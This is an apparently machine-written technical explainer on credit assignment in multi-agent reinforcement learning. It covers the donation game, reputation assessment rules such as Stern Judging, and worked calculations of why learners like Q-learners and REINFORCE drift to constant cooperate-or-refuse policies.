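# Credit assignment through other agents' assessments, and why learners settle on constant policies

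## How the reward for an act comes back through other agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, observes what follows, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Learning is harder when the reward arrives long after the action that earned it, with many other actions in between. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the credit assignment problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

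Credit assignment gets harder when an act affects the reward through other agents' opinions. A seller who packs a parcel carefully makes the effort today. The benefit comes weeks later, from strangers who read the first buyer's rating, and only if that buyer noticed the care and those strangers heed ratings. Learning agents in simplified versions of this situation often end up with a policy that ignores reputation. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method, and found that they mostly settled on refusing everyone. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, report constant outputs from four continuous-control methods and propose instead computing a gradient through the other agents' responses. A policy can become constant for different reasons, though,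 and telling them apart requires attention to the game, how agents judge each other, and the information available to each learning method.

### The donation game

When two agents meet, one is the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up $c$ of its own payoff to increase the recipient's by $b$, where $b > c > 0$. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes. Smit and Santos (2024) note in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* that refusing is always better for the donor in a single encounter. But with $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, an agent that plays each role once nets 2 if everyone helps and 0 if no one does. When both agents are donor and recipient at once, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, which is the version Anastassacos and colleagues use. Lin and colleagues let the donor choose any amount of help between 0 and 1.

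In the one-sided game, an agent choosing as a donor can lose reward but cannot gain any. It gains reward only as a recipient, when it makes no choice. A learner's record of rewards therefore pairs losses with its own acts and gains with other agents' acts, and nothing in the record connects the gains to the losses.

The connection runs through reputation. Suppose A helps B. Someone judges the act: a third-party observer in Smit and Santos's model, the recipient B in that of Lin and colleagues. The judgement enters A's reputation, a public record that later partners can read. Some rounds later C meets A, this time with C as donor, reads A's reputation and decides whether to help. Only then does A receive anything for having helped B:

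A's act → judgement of the act → A's reputation → C's act → A's reward.

This path includes two decisions by other agents, neither of which A controls. Meanwhile, A has probably acted again, and has received or missed help for reasons unrelated to B. The path also continues past its last arrow. Lin and colleagues point out that somebody will judge what C did to A, changing C's reputation and possibly how A treats C the next time they meet.

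B could return the favour itself if the two met again. This is direct reciprocity, in which the same pair interacts repeatedly and each conditions its behaviour on what the other did before. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from an agent who was not involved, so it depends on how the act is judged. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) strictly separates the two by letting any two players meet at most once, so nobody can retaliate or repay in person and an act can affect how a player is treated later only through reputation.

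### Three assessment rules

An assessment rule turns a donor's act into a judgement of that donor. The three rules below give each agent either a good or a bad reputation.

| The donor | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps a recipient in good standing | good | good | good |
| refuses a recipient in good standing | bad | bad | bad |
| helps a recipient in bad standing | good | good | bad |
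| refuses a recipient in bad standing | bad | good | good |

Image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998, is the simplest of the three rules. Helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. The other two rules also take the recipient's standing into account. Under Simple Standing, only refusing to help a recipient in good standing is bad. Under Stern Judging, helping a recipient in bad standing is also bad, so each encounter has exactly one right move. Pacheco and colleagues arrived at Stern Judging by simulating competition among 64 tribes of 64 inhabitants each. It won over more elaborate rules, including ones that take the donor's own earlier reputation into account.

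Reputation can discipline agents only if some agents refuse to help those with a bad reputation. Under image scoring, refusing damages the refuser's own reputation. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out that agents who follow the norm by defecting against defectors are then punished for it. A bad reputation also spreads, according to *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016). An agent that refuses one partner by mistake looks bad, the next agent refuses it and so looks bad too, and a few such mistakes can end in mutual defection.

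Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, turn this into an exact test. Write $\Delta v$ for the long-run worth of having a good reputation instead of a bad one, and $p(Y, a)$ for the probability that a donor comes out with a good reputation after doing $a$ to a recipient of standing $Y$. Helping is the best reply when

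$$[\,p(Y,\text{help}) - p(Y,\text{refuse})\,]\,\Delta v > c,$$

and refusing is the best reply when the inequality points the other way. Now take a population of discriminators, who help recipients in good standing and refuse those in bad standing. Discriminating is stable there only if the left side exceeds $c$ for good recipients and falls below $c$ for bad ones.

None of the three rules uses the donor's previous reputation, so a reputation lasts only until its owner's next turn as donor. In each round an agent is donor or recipient with equal probability. Among discriminators, a recipient in good standing collects $b$ more than one in bad standing and keeps its advantage for the next round. A donor is judged afresh, so its old reputation no longer matters. If $\Delta v$ is the value of a good reputation over a bad one, then $\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + \Delta v)$, which gives $\Delta v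 = b$, the benefit of one extra donation.

Suppose the judge assigns the wrong reputation with probability $\mu$. Under image scoring the bracket equals $1-2\mu$ for good and bad recipients alike, because the rule ignores the recipient's reputation. The bracket therefore can't be above $c/b$ for good recipients and below it for bad ones, so discriminating is never strictly better than both helping everyone and helping no one. Under Simple Standing the bracket is $1-2\mu$ for good recipients and 0 for bad ones, and under Stern Judging it is $1-2\mu$ and $-(1-2\mu)$. Under both of these rules, discriminating is strictly best when $b/c > 1/(1-2\mu)$. If the judge errs one time in ten, the benefit has to exceed 1.25 times the cost. Glynatsi and colleagues also allow for donors who mean to help and fail, and for refusals that look like help. With all three kinds of error at 10%, the threshold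 rises to about 1.54 for both rules, although a donor who deviates loses more under Stern Judging.

Image scoring can get around this if the judge forgives refusals with exactly the right probability, because the left side then equals $c$ for every recipient. Discriminators then do as well as everyone else but no better, so nothing keeps the population from drifting. Image scoring also does poorly in simulations and models. It did considerably worse than the other rules in the comparison by Pacheco and colleagues, and *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* summarises earlier work as finding that it generally cannot support cooperation rates above 50%.

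A good rule does not guarantee cooperation. If every agent always refuses, a good reputation brings no help, so $\Delta v$ is zero and refusing is the best reply to everyone under any of the three rules. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, a game where each player does best by doing what the others do, and which has both a good equilibrium and a bad one.

### Policies and returns

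A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action, or the probabilities of several actions, based on what it observes, which is usually called the state. A conditional policy, such as the standard example of the discriminator's policy, gives different outputs for different reputations. A constant policy gives the same output whatever reputation the agent observes, such as always refusing, always helping, or always giving the same amount when the amount of help can vary.

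The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten rounds away counts for about a third of its face value. Discounting matters here because the cost of helping comes at once and the benefit does not. Putting $\gamma$ into the recursion for the worth of a good reputation changes the answer from $b$ to $b/(2-\gamma)$, and since the new reputation takes effect only in the next round, helping a good recipient pays (with no errors of judgement) when

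$$\frac{\gamma b}{2-\gamma} > c.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the left side is about $0.82b$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is a third of $b$, so with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ the agent would be indifferent. A less patient agent would maximize its own discounted reward by refusing everyone, even in a population of perfect discriminators.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A learner with accurate action values has, for practical purposes, solved its credit assignment problem, because it can tell how much return each action leads to. The learner has to estimate these values from experience or use a method that doesn't need them.

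### Four ways to learn from the return

Let $\theta$ be the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ its expected return. A gradient-based learner estimates $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction to move $\theta$ to increase the expected return.

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, samples actions from the policy and makes each one more probable in proportion to the return that followed:

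$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t.$$

To use this estimator, the learner has to observe only its own states, actions and rewards, and needs no model of other agents. The estimator works for discrete and continuous choices and has no bias, meaning no systematic error, but it often has high variance, meaning that estimates differ widely from sample to sample (He and Wu, 2026, *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*). In the donation game, the variance arises because $G_t$ combines the help that A earned by helping B with every other cost and benefit that happened to follow. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) shows that subtracting a baseline, such as the average return from the same state, reduces the variance without introducing bias.

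Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the whole return. It moves the current estimate $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards a one-step target made of the immediate reward and the learner's own estimate for the next state:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

This is the target in Q-learning. The learner must observe each state, action, reward and next state, and the next state must include every change the action made that will matter later. Ding gives the conditions under which Q-learning provably reaches the optimal values, which include a fixed environment, a complete state and infinitely many visits to every combination of state and action. The environment is not fixed when other agents are learning at the same time. Smit and Santos avoid the one-step target and specify by hand how credit is assigned. In their method, a recipient attributes whatever it receives to its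 own most recent act as donor. This is sensible because, under the rules in the table, that act determined the recipient's current reputation.

Deterministic actor-critic methods suit actions that come in amounts. The policy $\mu_\theta$ outputs a single amount, and a critic, which is a learned estimate $Q_w$ of the action value, supplies the slope:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

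The learner needs the same observations as for temporal-difference learning, which usually trains the critic. The critic must accurately estimate how the return changes when the action changes slightly, not just the return at the current action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that averaging over states alone, without sampling actions, lowers the variance. It also notes that a deterministic policy does not explore, so a separate, noisier policy has to collect the data.

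The analytic gradient, or pathwise gradient, applies the chain rule through a differentiable model of how actions lead to rewards. For the short path from A to C, let A give the amount $a = \pi_\theta(s)$ to a recipient of standing $s$. The judge issues $\sigma = \varphi(a, s)$, A's reputation becomes $\rho = f(\sigma)$, and $k$ rounds later C gives $h(\rho)$. A's return from this path is $-ca + \gamma^k b\,h(\rho)$, and its gradient is

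$$\nabla_\theta J = \left(-c + \gamma^k b\,\frac{dh}{d\rho}\,\frac{d\rho}{d\sigma}\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}\right)\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

To use it, the learner must know how the judge and the later partner respond to small changes, or fit a differentiable surrogate model of each. The expression in brackets is the slope that the critic in a deterministic actor-critic method must learn from data. Under Stern Judging, the factor $\partial\sigma/\partial a$ is positive for a recipient in good standing and negative for one in bad standing, so the gradient pushes the two amounts in opposite directions whenever the benefit term outweighs $c$, which could produce a conditional policy.

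The pathwise form tends to have lower variance than the score function when both apply, though according to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), it also becomes noisy if the outcome is a rough function of the action. It also requires smooth quantities, whereas good and bad are discrete labels. He and Wu show that for common discrete variables, no pathwise estimator is exact for every differentiable function. Lin and colleagues therefore use reputations and judgements between 0 and 1, and accept some bias where they return to discrete actions.

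### Why a policy might become constant

Given all this, a learner that ends up always refusing, or always helping, may have got there in four ways.

The estimate may be too noisy. The best policy is conditional and the data contain the evidence for it, but the cost $c$ shows up every time the agent helps, while the help it gets in return is mixed in with everything else its partners do. Noise in an unbiased estimate pushes in both directions and does not by itself favour refusal. But an agent whose policy has drifted close to always refusing rarely helps, so it rarely collects the samples that would bring the policy back. More data per update or a better baseline should fix this.

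The learner's state may omit its own reputation, as in the experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues, where the state is only the opponent's reputation. If the next state looks the same after helping as after refusing, the one-step targets for the two actions differ only in the immediate reward. That reward is higher for refusing, so the learner comes to prefer refusing however much data it has. REINFORCE could still learn the difference, because the sampled return includes the later help whatever the state omits. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies Q-learners that observe their own reputation as well as their view of the opponent's, so leaving it out is a design choice.

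The population may not reward good reputation, or may reward it too little. Partners who always refuse make $\Delta v$ zero, and a low discount factor shrinks any benefit that does exist. An exact gradient would then lead to refusal just as a poor one would, so better estimation cannot help. The partners or the payoffs have to change. One remedy Anastassacos and colleagues try is seeding the population with agents that have fixed strategies.

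Finally, a learner may settle on a constant policy without failing at credit assignment, because the optimum itself may be constant even when partners respond to reputation. For example, the best reply of a lone learner among image-scoring discriminators is to help everyone whenever $(1-2\mu)b > c$. Lin and colleagues observe that most classical reputation populations, including some that follow Simple Standing or Stern Judging, have a constant best reply because reputations settle into a pattern in which the best response no longer depends on the state. If nearly every partner is in good standing, for instance, an agent that always helps and an agent that discriminates do the same thing in nearly every round and earn nearly the same reward.

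## A worked example with one donor, one observer and one later partner

The game below is small enough to work out by hand what each learning method would compute. The calculation is original, not a published result, and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

Agent A meets B, who is in good standing, and decides whether to help. Helping lowers A's reward by $c = 1$. An observer judges A under Stern Judging and gets the judgement wrong one time in ten. Later C meets A, reads A's reputation, and decides whether to give A a benefit of $b = 5$. C helps an agent in good standing with probability 0.9 and an agent in bad standing with probability 0.1. The episode then ends. Rewards are not discounted.

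### The exact slope

If A helps B, A gets a good reputation with probability 0.9. C then helps A with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and A's expected return is $-1 + 5 \times 0.82 = 3.1$. If A refuses, C helps with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and A's expected return is $5 \times 0.18 = 0.9$. Helping is therefore worth 2.2 more than refusing.

Let $p$ be the probability that A helps. A's expected return is $J(p) = 0.9 + 2.2p$, so its slope in $p$ is 2.2 everywhere. The slope also has a shorter form:

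$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = -c + b\,m\,r = -1 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 2.2.$$

Here $m = 0.9 - 0.1$ is how much helping raises the chance of a good reputation, and $r = 0.9 - 0.1$, the partner's responsiveness, is how much a good reputation raises the chance that C helps. The two factors multiply, so adding intermediaries lowers the expected benefit. With seven links of 0.8, the expected benefit would be 1.05, just above the cost, and with eight it would be 0.84.

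Learners usually adjust the log-odds $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of $p$, because $\theta$ can take any value. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ that a sampling method has to estimate is therefore $0.25 \times 2.2 = 0.55$.

### Estimating the slope from sampled returns

In log-odds units, the gradient of the log-probability in the score-function estimator is $1-p$ when A helps and $-p$ when A refuses, so at $p = 0.5$ it is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The average return at $p = 0.5$ is 2.0, which serves as the baseline. An episode can go four ways:

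| A's act | C's act | Probability | Return | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 0.41 | 4 | $0.5 \times (4-2) = 1.0$ |
| helps | refuses | 0.09 | −1 | $0.5 \times (-1-2) = -1.5$ |
| refuses | helps | 0.09 | 5 | $-0.5 \times (5-2) = -1.5$ |
| refuses | refuses | 0.41 | 0 | $-0.5 \times (0-2) = 1.0$ |

The mean is $0.82 \times 1.0 - 0.18 \times 1.5 = 0.55$, which is exactly right. The variance is $0.82 \times 1.0^2 + 0.18 \times 1.5^2 - 0.55^2 \approx 0.92$, giving a standard deviation of 0.96. About one episode in five pushes A towards refusing. The standard error of an average over $n$ episodes is $0.96/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to the size of the mean after $(0.96/0.55)^2 \approx 3$ episodes.

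Suppose A also has 50 other encounters as a recipient during the episode. In each of them A receives 5 with probability one half, whatever it did to B. One such receipt has a variance of $5^2 \times 0.25 = 6.25$, and 50 independent ones have a variance of 312.5. Their average total is 125, so the baseline rises from 2 to 127, which cancels the average but not the variance. Since the estimator multiplies the return by 0.5 or −0.5, the receipts add $0.25 \times 312.5 \approx 78$ to its variance. The standard deviation rises to about 8.9 while the mean stays at 0.55, so A now needs $(8.9/0.55)^2 \approx 260$ episodes before the mean equals one standard error. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) derives the same relation for agents that learn at the same time, showing that the choices of others add variance equal to the squared score times the variance of the return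 given the agent's own action.

The estimate is unbiased throughout. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, prove that the baseline does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of an agent's acts sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. In the example, A is as likely to multiply an unrelated receipt by 0.5 as by −0.5, so the receipt adds zero to the update on average. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) states that reward noise likewise raises the variance of REINFORCE without biasing it, provided the noise averages zero and is independent of the states and acts so far.

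An average over 260 episodes, enough to reach one standard error, still points towards refusal about one time in six. Reaching two standard errors takes over 1,000 episodes. But a learner that takes small steps doesn't need every step to be right, because errors in an unbiased estimate tend to cancel over many updates, so the noise here mainly slows learning.

Without the baseline, the estimator multiplies the whole return, which averages 127, by 0.5 or −0.5. Its standard deviation is then about 64, and A needs about 13,600 episodes instead of 260.

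With the baseline in place, each further unrelated receipt adds about five episodes to the number required. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) also finds proportional growth, but for a different reason. It considers tasks with one bounded reward at the end, where more acts share that reward as the task gets longer, and its bound on the estimator's noise grows in proportion to the number of steps. A real donor with ten turns would have this problem too. The full-return version of REINFORCE weights every act in an episode by the same return (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the donor would credit each turn with the consequences of the other nine.

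But the variance does not always grow in proportion to length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that it also depends on the baseline, on how the scores of different acts vary together and on which episodes occur, so no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. In the example, the count of 260 assumes that the 50 receipts are independent. If they all rose and fell together, for example because A's partners were all generous in some episodes and all stingy in others, the variance of their sum would be 50 times larger and A would need about 12,900 episodes.

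A also needs more episodes as its policy approaches a constant. At $p = 0.05$ the true gradient in log-odds units is only $0.0475 \times 2.2 \approx 0.10$, and with the 50 receipts A needs about 1,400 episodes before that gradient equals one standard error of its estimate. A would help B in only about 70 of them. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives a similar result for a choice between a common act and a rare, better one. If the policy picks the better act with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the signal-to-noise ratio of a one-sample REINFORCE gradient is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

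Li applies the same criterion of one standard error to a harder kind of delay, in which a single wrong choice anywhere in a sequence forfeits the final reward. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of choices still to come. Unrelated receipts are a milder problem because they add noise without shrinking the signal, whereas each extra intermediary multiplies the signal by 0.8 in the example.

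### Removing the unrelated receipts

If A knew which receipts its treatment of B could not affect, it could leave them out. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* shows that this introduces no bias, just as a baseline introduces none, because a reward that does not depend on an agent's act can only add noise to the gradient for that act. The 2021 paper proposes working out, at each moment, which agents' rewards an agent can influence. If A could do this perfectly, its 260 episodes would fall back to 3.

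*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) measured the effect in a widely used policy-gradient method. At intervals during training, it computed the gradient with and without decoupling on each of 100 independent batches of data collected from a single policy. Decoupling tended to avoid the spikes in gradient variance that occurred without it.

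Smit and Santos use a similar rule for reputation and credit whatever an agent receives to its latest act as donor. If a reputation averaged many past judgements, this rule would miss part of the benefit of an act, because A's older acts would still affect what A receives.

Another remedy compares what happened with what would have happened under a different act, holding luck fixed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tested this in a task of 100 steps. The first act chose between a branch where the last act determined the reward and a branch where the reward was a coin toss. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. This gave the total reward a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the two branches differed by about 0.5 at best. Without the noise, several standard methods did as well as the comparison method or better.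 With it, REINFORCE and PPO, a more elaborate policy-gradient method, both failed, and the comparison method did best because the shared noise cancelled in the difference. If A could simulate the rest of the episode, the same comparison would cancel the 50 receipts.

### A one-step target without A's own reputation

Suppose A learns from one-step targets and its state contains only the standing of the agent it meets, as in the experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues. After A deals with B, the next state is C's standing, which A's treatment of B does not affect.

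At $p = 0.5$, C helps A half the time, so the next state has a value of $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ whether A helped or refused. The target for helping is $-1 + 2.5 = 1.5$, and the target for refusing is $0 + 2.5 = 2.5$.

If the state includes A's own reputation, A's reputation in the next state is either good or bad. The state with a good reputation is worth 4.5, because C then helps with probability 0.9, and the state with a bad reputation is worth 0.5. This gives the correct targets for both actions, $-1 + 0.9 \times 4.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 3.1$ for helping and $0.1 \times 4.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ for refusing.

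| | Own reputation omitted | Own reputation included |
|---|---|---|
| Value of helping | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Value of refusing | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Advantage of helping | −1 | 2.2 |

More data doesn't change the −1, which reflects only the cost of helping. The error also wouldn't be obvious from the critic's average prediction, which is 2.0 in both columns and matches the average return. The incomplete critic undervalues helping by 1.6 and overvalues refusing by the same amount. As A shifts towards refusing, the value of the next state falls from 2.5 to 0.9 and the advantage stays at −1, so A loses more than half of its return while following the critic's estimates.

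*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates this kind of bias with two labelled doors, one leading to treasure and the other to a tiger. Both rooms are dark, so the learner cannot tell which one it has entered. One-step learning gives "dark room" a single value, and therefore gives the same value to standing at either door. Yet the agent could choose correctly using the labels, which are visible when it has to choose. Similarly, A can decide to help B without knowing its own reputation, but the critic needs that information to learn that helping is worthwhile.

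*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) calculates exactly how far such a bias can take a learner from a policy it could have used. The task is to control a visible quantity that a hidden one keeps disturbing. The best policy based on the visible quantity has a control cost only 10.4% higher than that of the ideal controller, which sees everything. However, the expected update of a one-step actor-critic learner settles at a policy whose control cost is 35% higher than that of the best available policy. In all six simulated runs that started at the best available policy, the learner moved away from it. The bias in this task takes a different form, an exaggerated estimate of how sharply value varies with the visible quantity, but a critic that sees the full state removes it, as in the table.

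Gözel also finds that looking further ahead before relying on the critic moves the resting point back to the optimum, whereas giving the agent a memory of past observations made no difference in those experiments. A standard way to look further ahead is to mix the critic's estimate with the return that actually followed, giving the observed return a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In A's case, the learned advantage of helping then becomes

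$$-1 + 3.2\,\lambda,$$

where 3.2 is the benefit $b\,m\,r$. It turns positive once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.31. If C comes along $k$ steps after B, with nothing in between that reveals A's reputation, the 3.2 is multiplied by $\lambda^k$ instead, and at $k = 5$ the weight has to exceed 0.79. A larger weight also lets more of the unrelated receipts into the target, so A would be exchanging bias for variance.

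A gap between the two kinds of estimate can show that information is missing. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes comparing value estimates made with different $\lambda$. These estimates agree when the observations capture the full state and almost always differ when the observations do not. Here the two advantage estimates would be −1 and 2.2, and their difference, 3.2, is the benefit that the incomplete critic misses.

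Lin and colleagues compared their method with actor-critic learners whose critics receive the same input as the policy, and the policy that chooses donations takes the recipient's reputation as input. Those critics may therefore have lacked the information they needed, so sampling noise may not fully explain their constant outputs.

Including A's reputation makes the final answer right, but learning can still be slow. One-step targets pass a delayed reward back one step at a time. With all values starting at zero, the learner first finds that helping gives a reward of −1 and refusing gives 0. The later benefit reaches the decision about B only after repeated updates of the states in between. Li and colleagues show that when the only reward comes at the end of a chain, one-step learning needs a number of episodes proportional to the chain's length. They also tested a task where the agent could,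 at every step, continue for no immediate reward or stop and take about half the final reward. All the standard methods collapsed once the chain was 15 steps long, even though every learner was given one perfect attempt at the start. The state in that task was complete, so a learner can end up taking the immediate reward even when it isn't missing any information.

### The analytic gradient

Given $b$, $c$, $m$ and $r$, a single pass through the chain gives the analytic gradient, $-1 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 2.2$. The 50 unrelated receipts don't affect it, because their derivative with respect to A's act is zero.

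The accuracy of this gradient depends on A's model of the other agents. If the model gives C a responsiveness of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the gradient becomes $-1 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.2$, and A learns to refuse. The sign changes at a responsiveness of 0.25, where the expected benefit equals the cost. If the model assumes that C ignores reputation, the gradient is −1, the same as with the critic that omits A's reputation.

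Part of the advantage over the score function comes from using more information. To estimate $r$, A has to record its own reputation and C's act separately from everything else. After 20 episodes, if A is in good standing in half of them, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.13, so a true value of 0.8 would lie four standard errors above the point where the sign changes. The score-function estimator needed 260 episodes to reach one standard error, but it used only the total return. A sampled method that also isolated C's contribution would need far fewer episodes.

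### A single output for all recipients

So far B has been in good standing. If B is in bad standing, Stern Judging reverses the judgement, so helping lowers A's chance of a good reputation from 0.9 to 0.1. The factor $m$ becomes −0.8, and the slope is $-1 - 3.2 = -4.2$. A should therefore help recipients in good standing and refuse those in bad standing.

A policy that cannot yet tell them apart has only one probability of helping, which it applies to everyone. A neural network at the start of training is often close to this, with nearly the same output for every input. If a share $g$ of recipients is good, the slope for that single probability is the weighted average

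$$2.2\,g - 4.2\,(1-g) = 6.4\,g - 4.2.$$

It is zero at $g \approx 0.656$. Above that share, the policy moves towards helping everyone, and below it, towards refusing everyone. This holds for the exact gradient, so either outcome can occur without noise or a missing reputation.

In general the slope is $-c + b\,m\,r\,(2g-1)$, with $m$ measured for good recipients, and the dividing line is

$$g^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c}{b\,m\,r}\right).$$

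The dividing line is always above one half, and it rises as observers become less accurate or partners less responsive. If the observer erred 25% of the time instead of 10%, $m$ would be 0.5 and the dividing line would be 0.75. In a population with 70% good recipients, the policy would then move toward refusal, even though helping good recipients would still be worth 1 more than refusing them.

The other two assessment rules give different dividing lines, because helping a bad recipient improves A's reputation under image scoring but only lowers A's payoff under Simple Standing.

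| Rule | Slope, good recipient | Slope, bad recipient | Constant policy moves to helping when | Loss from always helping at $g = 0.96$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 2.2 | 2.2 | always | 0 |
| Simple Standing | 2.2 | −1 | $g > 0.31$ | 0.04 |
| Stern Judging | 2.2 | −4.2 | $g > 0.656$ | 0.17 |

The last column compares always helping with the best policy, per donation turn. Under Stern Judging, always helping earns $0.04 \times 4.2 \approx 0.17$ less. Compared with refusing everyone, the best policy earns 2.11 more per turn and always helping earns 1.94 more, which is 92% of the possible gain.

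The share of 0.96 comes from a simulation by Lin and colleagues, in which 100 agents followed Stern Judging for 5,000 rounds with some noise in both acting and judging. About 96% were in good standing. If every agent were as error-prone as the observer and C, acting correctly 90% of the time and receiving a correct judgement 90% of the time, only 82% would be in good standing. Always helping would then reduce the payoff by 0.76 per turn, so how close constant cooperation comes to the best policy depends heavily on the error rates.

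The same pattern appears when the learner uses the analytic gradient. Lin and colleagues tested their own method in populations of 5 to 30 agents, where all the agents other than the learner followed Stern Judging. They report that the method settled on flat cooperation and earned 93–95% of the payoff under full cooperation.

Once a policy has moved towards helping everyone, the remaining improvement is hard to find by sampling. Suppose $g = 0.96$ and the policy helps both kinds of recipient with probability 0.95, but can now adjust each probability separately. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing bad recipients is $0.04 \times 0.0475 \times 4.2 \approx 0.008$. It is small because bad recipients are rare and the policy seldom refuses them. With the 50 unrelated receipts, the score-function estimator would need roughly 10,000 episodes to reduce its standard error to the size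 of that gradient. Computing the gradient analytically would avoid the noise, but the gradient would be just as small.

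## Q-learners that defect although good reputation could pay

In the worked example, C already responds to reputation, so A only has to learn that it does. When every agent is still learning, a good reputation brings no benefit until some agent starts responding to it. Anastassacos and colleagues tested this harder case in an early experiment. They imposed Stern Judging on ten agents and had each one learn by tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for every combination of state and action.

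Each episode consisted of 200 random encounters in which both agents decided simultaneously whether to help the other. One judgement in a thousand was wrong. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01, and throughout training they chose a random action 10% of the time. The results are averages over the second half of training and 20 random seeds.

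When the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached about 40%. When the recipient gained five times as much, cooperation was barely higher than under a rule that labels everyone bad whatever they do. Evolutionary models of a population this size predict about 70% at that ratio. In those models, agents copy whole strategies from more successful agents, so a discriminator strategy can appear whole and spread. A Q-learner has to learn the same strategy one table entry at a time, from its own rewards.

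### Agreeing on what a label means

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the failure to the bad equilibrium in which everyone refuses to cooperate, which still exists under a good rule. They add two reasons why learners would drift towards it. Each learner treats the others' behaviour as fixed, although the others are learning too. Early behaviour is also erratic, so the first observations don't reliably predict how partners will act later.

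The agents also have to agree on which label deserves help, and under Stern Judging either label can work. Agents that do the reverse of discriminators help partners in bad standing and refuse those in good standing. Stern Judging assigns bad standing for both acts, so these agents are always in bad standing and all help each other. A population can therefore cooperate fully under either convention, provided all its agents follow the same one. If it is split evenly between the two, each camp refuses the other and only half of all encounters result in help.

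A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what this does to the incentives. Let $x$ be the share of an agent's partners who discriminate in the usual way and $y$ the share who follow the mirrored convention. Helping a good partner earns a good label for the next round. That label attracts help from the first group and loses it from the second, so helping pays only if

$$\gamma b\,(x-y) > c.$$

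With $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the usual discriminators have to outnumber the mirrored ones by about 20 percentage points. If the agents start with arbitrary tables, $x$ and $y$ will be roughly equal. Even if many agents respond to labels, a good label would then bring no net benefit, and the only consistent difference between helping and refusing would be the cost $c$.

The labels don't identify the defectors at this stage. An agent that always defects gets a bad label after defecting against a good partner and a good label after defecting against a bad one. In a population of such agents, about half have a good label at any time.

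### Adding agents that never learn

The first remedy replaced some learners with fixed reciprocators, which are discriminators whose strategy never changes. Anastassacos and colleagues kept the benefit at five times the cost and trained the remaining learners for 50,000 episodes. Cooperation jumped when 20% of the population was fixed, and the same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. The learners adopted the reciprocators' strategy. The mirrored convention disappeared, as expected when the fixed agents all use the labels the same way. Reciprocators did not have this effect under the useless rule.

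The inequality above puts the threshold in nearly the same place. Suppose the other learners all refuse everyone, so that only the fixed agents respond to reputation. Then $y = 0$, and helping a good partner pays when

$$x > \frac{c}{\gamma b} \approx 0.202.$$

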